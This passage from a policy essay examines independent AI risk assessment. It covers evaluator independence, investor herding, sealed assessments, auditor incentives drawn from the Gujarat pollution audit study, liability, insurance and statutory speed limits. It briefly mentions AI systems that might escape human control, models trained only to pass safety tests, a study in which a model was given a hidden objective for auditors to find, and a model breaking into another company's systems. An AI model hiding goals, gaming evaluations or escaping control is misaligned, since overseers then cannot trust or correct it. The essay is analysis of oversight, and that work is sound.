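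Embedded evaluators can look at training, which addresses that gap, but they may still share others. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the tests. She therefore thinks it is too early to talk about auditing. Financial auditors can follow rules that many other auditors have tried and corrected, while AI evaluators are still partly inventing their methods. If developers settle on one evaluator now, they may all end up relying on early methods that haven't been corrected in this way.

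The evaluators and developers know each other well. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR would fail the independence test for an accountant, and adds that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and that METR takes no money from frontier developers.

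These ties do not show that METR has softened any finding, and its public account of Anthropic's redactions suggests some willingness to embarrass its host. The field is small, and few people outside it could do the work. A subtler danger is that friends and former colleagues tend to worry about the same things. The professional pressure that DiMaggio and Powell describe helped frameworks and embedded evaluators spread quickly, and it could do the same for a mistaken assumption.

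Accenture comes from outside that circle and knows how businesses use AI. But Anthropic pays for its work, even though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Adding evaluators from other backgrounds helps only if they also use different methods. If Accenture ran tests that METR had designed, its sign-off would not give Anthropic a second opinion.

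Sharing an evaluator also has advantages. A team that has seen inside four companies can tell when one is unusually careless, much as inspectors from the nuclear industry's institute can compare one plant with another. The team may also pass good ideas from one company to another, if confidentiality rules allow it.

### Which developer do the others copy?

Suppose three developers test each new model for 30, 20 and 10 days. The average rises from 20 days to 30 if they all copy the most careful developer, but falls to 10 if they all copy the least careful. Their testing times end up the same either way, so convergence alone doesn't show whether safety has improved.

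Whether developers copy a safeguard or make it conditional on their rivals depends partly on how much they would lose by acting alone. Letting in an evaluator takes staff time and risks embarrassment, but it need not delay the next model. A pause gives rivals a chance to get ahead. This may be why Anthropic, within eight months, abandoned its promise to pause and then committed to embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did. Altman copied the commitment to evaluators almost at once. Nobody could easily copy the promise to pause without losing ground, and developers instead made their hardest safeguards conditional on what their rivals did.

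Whether copied practices hold up also depends on what outsiders can see. Anyone can check whether a developer has published a framework or announced an evaluator, so a company without either looks careless beside its rivals. But few people can check how long a test took or what an evaluator was not allowed to read. A developer can therefore copy the leader's visible practices while being no more careful than its least careful rival about everything else. Investors may encourage this without meaning to. A fund that asks only whether a developer has an embedded evaluator treats Apollo Research's four months, Transluce's six weeks and METR's team at Anthropic as equivalent.

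## What could keep risk assessment independent when investors follow one another?

Asking better questions would help a fund only if someone trustworthy had gathered the answers and was free to share them. Imitation, free-riding and harm to outsiders weaken safety checks in different ways, so they need different remedies. Some would make investors better informed without slowing the race between developers.

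| What goes wrong | Possible remedy | Whose behaviour it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Investors see one another's choices but not the evidence | Publish test results and reasons | Investors |
| Early choices determine later ones | Collect assessments before anyone sees the others | Investors |
| Everyone benefits from a check, so nobody pays for it | Share the cost or require the check | Investors and developers |
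| Outsiders bear most of the harm | Liability and compulsory insurance | Developers, including how fast they race |
| Investors have influence but don't use it for safety | Safety conditions in funding agreements | The developer that signs |
| Each developer hurries because its rivals might | Limits on speed that bind all of them | All developers in the race |

### Publishing the evidence

In the cascade example, Dan learned nothing from Carol's purchase, but he could have learned from her signal if she had published it. A lead investor could also publish a list of what it examined. If the list covered revenue and contracts but no safety tests, the other funds would know they could not rely on the lead investor's review for safety.

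The US government did not plan to publish its voluntary framework for safety reviews of frontier models, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. President Trump ordered officials to create the framework in June 2026, and leading developers accepted it at a White House meeting in August. Developers can reportedly give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. The framework is said to cover closed models that have "state-of-the-art" abilities and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither term had a clear definition.

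If a developer releases a model after such a review, investors can't tell which dangers officials tested for or how worried the officials were. Investors may still treat the release as a sign that the model is safe.

In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other advocacy groups urged Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that national security might justify withholding some parts. But they warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could hurt smaller developers and lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees.

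Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knows the exact test questions can train a model to pass them, and a detailed account of how a model helped plan an attack could help an attacker. But those reasons don't justify hiding which dangers a test covers, what result would cause concern or how confident the assessor is. An assessor could publish this information and explain how any redactions affect the conclusion.

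Evidence from restaurant hygiene suggests that publishing a simple grade may not be enough. Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998. In 2003 Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that hygiene scores had risen and hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by about 20%. But when Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the figures in 2019, they found that a salmonella outbreak before the reform had distorted the comparison, and they found no clear health benefit from the grades.

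### Judging before looking

If investors each have a signal that is right 70% of the time, nine who pool their signals will be wrong about 10% of the time and five will be wrong 16% of the time, compared with 25% in a cascade. Funds could pool their signals by giving sealed assessments to a neutral party, which would then reveal them all at once.

Sealed assessments could also encourage more funds to check. In the cascade example, only Ann bought a signal when signals cost money. Suppose instead that eleven investors each submit a sealed assessment and then decide using all eleven. Each investor's $200,000 check lowers the chance of a wrong verdict by about two percentage points. That reduction is worth about $206,000 to her, so she has just enough reason to pay. A twelfth investor would not pay, because one more assessment could at most produce a tie.

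Sealed assessments work only if investors report honestly. Funds competing for the same shares might withhold good news or exaggerate bad news to put others off. Sealed assessments would probably be easier to arrange among partners in one firm, or among outside evaluators who don't stand to gain from the deal.

In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts, and let some of them see other people's answers between attempts. Their answers grew more alike and they became more confident, but the group's accuracy did not improve. In 2017 Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found that discussion could improve a group's estimates when everyone had equal influence. When one person was at the centre of the network, the others moved towards that person's opinion, whether it was right or wrong. Funding rounds with a famous lead investor look more like this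 centralised network.

Investors could follow a government verdict just as they follow a famous investor. Suppose the verdict is right 80% of the time. If everyone follows it, everyone is wrong 20% of the time. If nine investors have already submitted independent assessments that are each right 70% of the time, combining these with the verdict, and giving the verdict more weight because it is more reliable, reduces the error rate to about 7%. The government would therefore do better to announce its verdict after the other assessments are in. The gain disappears if all nine investors have relied on the same test report from the developer.

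### Who should choose and pay the assessor?

In the earlier example, a check costing $600,000 was worth $400,000 to each of five funds. If three refused to pay, the other two would still gain by splitting the bill, so each fund has reason to refuse and hope that others pay. A compulsory levy on funding rounds would prevent this. For example, a 0.1% levy on Anthropic's $65 billion round in 2026 would have raised $65 million.

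Ali's principle that people buy information only if it could change their choice also suggests that the fund should pay for difficult tests whose results could overturn a favourable consensus. Another questionnaire that every developer passes would add very little.

Developers will choose the first auditors under the White House accord. The six signatories agreed in December 2026 to hire them by the end of the month, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The commitments are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The companies have until January 31 to adopt minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so they may hire auditors before deciding what standards to meet.

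The best evidence on who should choose an auditor comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, factories with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions every year. The state rechecked auditors' qualifications every two years, a factory could use the same firm for only three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Yet factories could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, often less than it cost to take the readings, and some auditors were probably inventing the readings.

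Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. They took 473 factories and randomly chose half for a reform with four parts:

1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor, and the factory had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurement and a modest profit.
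3. Independent engineers made surprise visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, when 59% actually did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. Under the reform, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully in the factories where the reform applied, so the improvement did not come just from replacing bad auditors.

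The factories also cut their emissions, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest factories cut most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. Duflo and colleagues introduced all four parts of the reform together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped.

This is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives affect what it reports, but copying the system for AI would be difficult. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again a few weeks later, but AI evaluators have no such settled method. Random assignment also requires plenty of qualified assessors, and few people are qualified to assess AI.

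AI researchers could check risk assessors by planting faults in a model for them to find. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could use the model but not examine its inner workings or training data, failed. A regulator could set similar tests for assessors, though finding a planted fault would not guarantee that they could find one that arose unintentionally.

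US proposals for regular assessments differ over who would do them. Anthropic's draft bill would use evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, and an evaluator that found an imminent risk of certain serious harms would have to report it within 72 hours (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)). The payment rule would prevent a developer from openly paying for a favourable verdict, but an evaluator might still hesitate to deliver bad news if the developer could choose a different one next time.

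A bill that Anthropic drafted also raises the danger of capture. It would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill serves Anthropic's business interests and could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic called the proposals sensible policies that it had publicly supported since June.

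Three members of the House of Representatives have proposed a much stronger law, the SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Two competing bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organisations (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None of the three had become law by early December 2026.

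The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers. But the institute notes that the strength of a testing requirement depends on the agency's capacity. Under one proposal it examined, a developer could release its model if the government's testers missed their deadline. Nuclear regulators fell badly behind when reactor orders surged, and an understaffed AI agency could do the same.

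Compulsory audits also cost small companies proportionately more. An early draft of an AI bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan dealt with this by requiring audits only of developers with more than $500 million in revenue (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026)). A $10 million audit would cost such a company less than 2% of its annual revenue. But this threshold would exempt a company that had raised $2 billion before selling anything, even if it was training a very capable model. A threshold based on computing power or money raised would be more likely to include it.

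### Making developers pay for harm to others

Liability could give developers more reason than better audits would to prevent harm to other people, because developers would have to pay for it. The SAFE AI Act draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This could cover a model that broke into another company's systems during a test, but it might not cover one that helped a user make a weapon, since the user would have intended the harm. Trahan's CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

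In a negligence case, the victim must prove that the developer was careless. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, argues that victims can rarely do this because the evidence is inside the company. It proposes strict liability, under which the developer pays even if nobody can prove carelessness, as the law already requires for dangerous activities such as blasting. The institute also objects that developers use contracts to shift responsibility onto the smaller businesses that buy their models.

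Liability restrains a company less when it couldn't pay the damages, as with the earlier developer that had $5 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $50 billion accident. If the law required insurance for the full $50 billion, the insurer would have to charge at least $500 million to cover the expected claims. The insurer could charge far less once it had confirmed that the $200 million precaution worked, so the developer would save money by taking the precaution.

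An insurer that can't tell whether a precaution works will charge the same with or without it, which removes the developer's financial incentive to take it. Insurers' recent exclusions suggest that many are not ready to price AI risks, let alone insure a developer for $50 billion. International law requires insurance for ships that carry more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo and makes their owners liable for most spills without proof of fault, but it caps what they owe. A similar cap might persuade insurers to cover AI, but outsiders would still bear any harm above it, as they do after a nuclear accident.

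The law could also make investors directly liable for accidents. In 1991 the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed making shareholders pay for the harm a company causes, in proportion to the shares they own. The fund in the earlier example owned a tenth of a developer and gained $25 million from the developer's fast plan, which added 0.9 percentage points to the chance of a $50 billion accident. If the fund owed a tenth of the damage, the fast plan would raise its expected cost by $45 million, so it would prefer the careful plan. But if the fund had only $1 billion to pay with, its expected cost would rise by just $9 million and it would still prefer the fast plan. Such a rule might also drive investors away from useful companies that carry some risk of an accident.

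### Conditions attached to the money

Investors could demand precautions without waiting for a new law. For example, a lead investor could hold back half its investment until an independent assessor had tested the developer's next model. If other funds copied these terms, more developers would have their models tested independently.

Funding agreements have already shaped how AI developers are run. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it restrained its investors by making them agree that its duty to its charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. In 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, but could cut the total by as much as half if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. SoftBank's earlier contract with Cruise tied money to commercial readiness. Investors can attach demanding conditions when they care enough about the outcome, but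 no well-known AI contract releases money only after an outside safety test.

A closer precedent is the Equator Principles, a voluntary set of environmental and social standards that ten banks adopted in 2003 for financing large projects such as dams and pipelines. For the riskiest projects, the standards now call for a review by an independent consultant, and borrowers promise in the loan contract to follow an agreed plan. Many other banks later joined, which shows that the practice can spread among competitors but doesn't show that it has reduced harm.

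Competition makes it difficult for investors to require a popular AI developer to pass safety tests as a condition of funding, because the developer can take money from a fund that asks for less. An investor may also waive the condition after a failed test, since delaying the model could reduce the value of the investor's shares. To prevent this, the contract could let an outside party decide whether the developer passed. Even then, the developer might choose an easy test and treat the condition as a formality.

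### Limits that bind every developer

A direct limit on speed would work whether or not investors had copied one another.

The SAFE AI Act draft would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how quickly developers increase their models' capabilities, or the resources they use to develop them. The center could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would effectively let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill's sponsors also want civil penalties and would let states adopt stricter rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

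Liability could also slow the race, because it would make each developer take into account more of the danger it creates for others. In Gan's model, taking all of it into account lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 33%. But unlike a speed limit, liability depends on collecting damages, and after such a catastrophe there might be no developer left with the money to pay.

Enforcing the limit depends on measuring progress well enough, and an American law would not bind developers elsewhere. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt dangerous models, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. In Gan's racing scenario, developers get through the entire takeoff period in that time.
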